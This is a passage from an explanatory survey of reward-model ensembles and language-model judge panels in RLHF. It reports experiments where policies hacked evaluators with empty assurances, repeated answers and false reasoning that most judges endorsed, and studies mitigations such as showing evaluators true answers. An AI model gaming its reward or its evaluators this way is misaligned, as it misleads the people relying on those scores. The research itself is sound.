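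Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next, on the theory that labels are most useful where its members disagree. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. To test whether this was because all the comparisons were about equally informative, they trained a reward model on the complete human data and used it to generate new labels, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They then ranked the comparisons by how much the members disagreed and, separately, by how wrong the ensemble was. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.36, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13 percent of the variation in the ranking of errors.

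The labels in this second test were correct on average, so misspecification cannot have weakened the correlation. Disagreement between the members mostly failed to reflect even statistical error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, in that summaries given a 70 percent chance of winning won roughly 70 percent of the time.

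Gleave and Irving measured the correlation on ordinary summaries, before any policy had optimized against the ensemble. Disagreement may become more informative under optimization, as the growing variance in Coste and colleagues' experiments suggests. It could also become less informative if the policy finds answers that all members overrate. The outcome probably depends on how long optimization continues.

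### Panels of language models

A language model can also grade answers without any fine-tuning on comparisons, so it is easy to assemble a panel from models that different companies trained on different data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a panel. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An evaluator model then read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes".

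The training method was a variant of GRPO without a critic, so value estimation error played no part in the outcome. Accuracy first rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, close to the result of training on the true answers, even though the model evaluated its own solutions. But when training continued much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" or repeated the final answer over and over.

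Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with four: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral NeMo. The reward, now the average of their log-probabilities, rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The model had learned to produce patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the evaluators' log-probabilities and did not try taking the minimum. Averaging logarithms already lets one low probability reduce the result sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the average log-probability corresponds to 31 percent, while the ordinary average would be 75 percent. A minimum would have reduced the result further, and could have helped if one evaluator had consistently rejected the false solutions.

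Other work has measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite two 2025 studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, which document correlated failures across large model families. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 items with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On about half of those 51 items, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

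All nine judges on Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5 percent, but these were ordinary items that nobody had optimized against the panel. Training a policy on the panel's verdicts would create an incentive to produce more items like those 51. They are the items that matter when taking the minimum over the nine judges, because at least one judge was right on every other item.

Afrin and Shihab's own audits add some selection pressure. In one, a panel of four judges from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5. They measured the judges' errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks like error the judges share, so the true effective size may be somewhat larger.

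Their second audit used GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and panels of up to five judges picked the one they rated best. At least one solution was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems. The mean of all five judges' scores picked a correct solution on 12 problems, and the minimum did on 13. The single judge that had done best on separate data picked a correct solution on 9. These differences could easily be chance, and no rule was clearly better or worse than the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and they overestimated the quality of their picks considerably less.

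Adding judges helped a little, but a panel of five still passed over a correct solution on about 32 of the 44 problems. Replacing the mean with the minimum made no measurable difference. These results come from one task and one weak model.

### Different seeds and different evidence

The ensembles in these experiments differ in how much their members had in common. Models with different pretraining made a better ensemble than models with different fine-tuning. Models from different companies differ even more, yet Rentschler and Roberts' panel endorsed the same bad solutions, and Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent ones, possibly because all the judges had only the text of the answer. If a false solution reads like a correct one, a second judge may well make the same mistake as the first.

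Three additional evaluators had not prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts had more success when, on a small fraction of the problems, they showed the evaluator the true answer before asking whether the solution was correct. When they did this for 10 percent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. At 1 percent, it declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough, though Rentschler and Roberts did not test this. Suppose the evaluator gives an honest solution a "Yes" probability of 95 percent and a deceptive one 99 percent. Deception then gains 0.04 in log-probability each time it works. If an evaluator with the answer gives the deceptive solution 0.1 percent, deception loses 6.9. One such loss outweighs about 166 gains, so giving the evaluator the answer to one problem in a hundred is enough to make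 deception earn less reward than honesty on average. The policy also cannot distinguish the problems with answers from the rest.

Asking the same evaluator a different question can also provide different evidence. In another experiment, models received the true answer along with each problem during training and a random wrong answer at test time. Models trained to produce correct answers learned to justify whatever answer they had received. This happened even when a program accurately checked their answers against the true ones, because copying the true answer earned full reward. Rentschler and Roberts then rewarded a model for solutions that led logically from the question to an answer, whether or not the answer was correct. At test time, this model ignored the wrong answers and solved over 80 percent of the problems.

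Rewards that measure different things can also conflict. For a reading task, Rentschler and Roberts added together a reward for matching the known answer and a reward for an evaluator's judgement that the text supported the answer. On passages that contradict common knowledge, where a model should follow the passage, accuracy was 70.4 percent with both rewards and 61.8 percent with the first alone. But adding the second reward lowered average accuracy on the kinds of question used in training from 62.1 to 57.0 percent. About two thirds of this loss came from one dataset, DROP, which requires reasoning over the details of a paragraph.

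People can also label new answers as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns about lists or long summaries when the policy begins to exploit them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It also treats the gold model's labels as correct, so it applies to shared statistical error but not to rater bias.

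A recent experiment suggests that correcting known exploits once does not prevent overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds the behaviours a policy is exploiting and penalizes them during training. For comparison, the paper also trains a new reward model on these behaviours. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, and a policy trained on it still overoptimized. True quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

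No experiment has yet compared different seeds with different kinds of evidence while keeping the number of members and the rule for combining them fixed. Rentschler and Roberts' true answers were a different kind of evidence from the panel's verdicts, but they were also far more reliable. The results so far still favour using different kinds of evidence. Members shared many errors even when they had different seeds or were entirely different models, while a few independently checked answers nearly stopped the policy from exploiting the errors that remained.

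Such checks are easiest to find for problems with definite answers. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families as possible measures of true quality. On GSM8K, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one judge ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. That is plenty of disagreement for an ensemble, but without a further check a designer cannot tell which judge, if either, measures quality.
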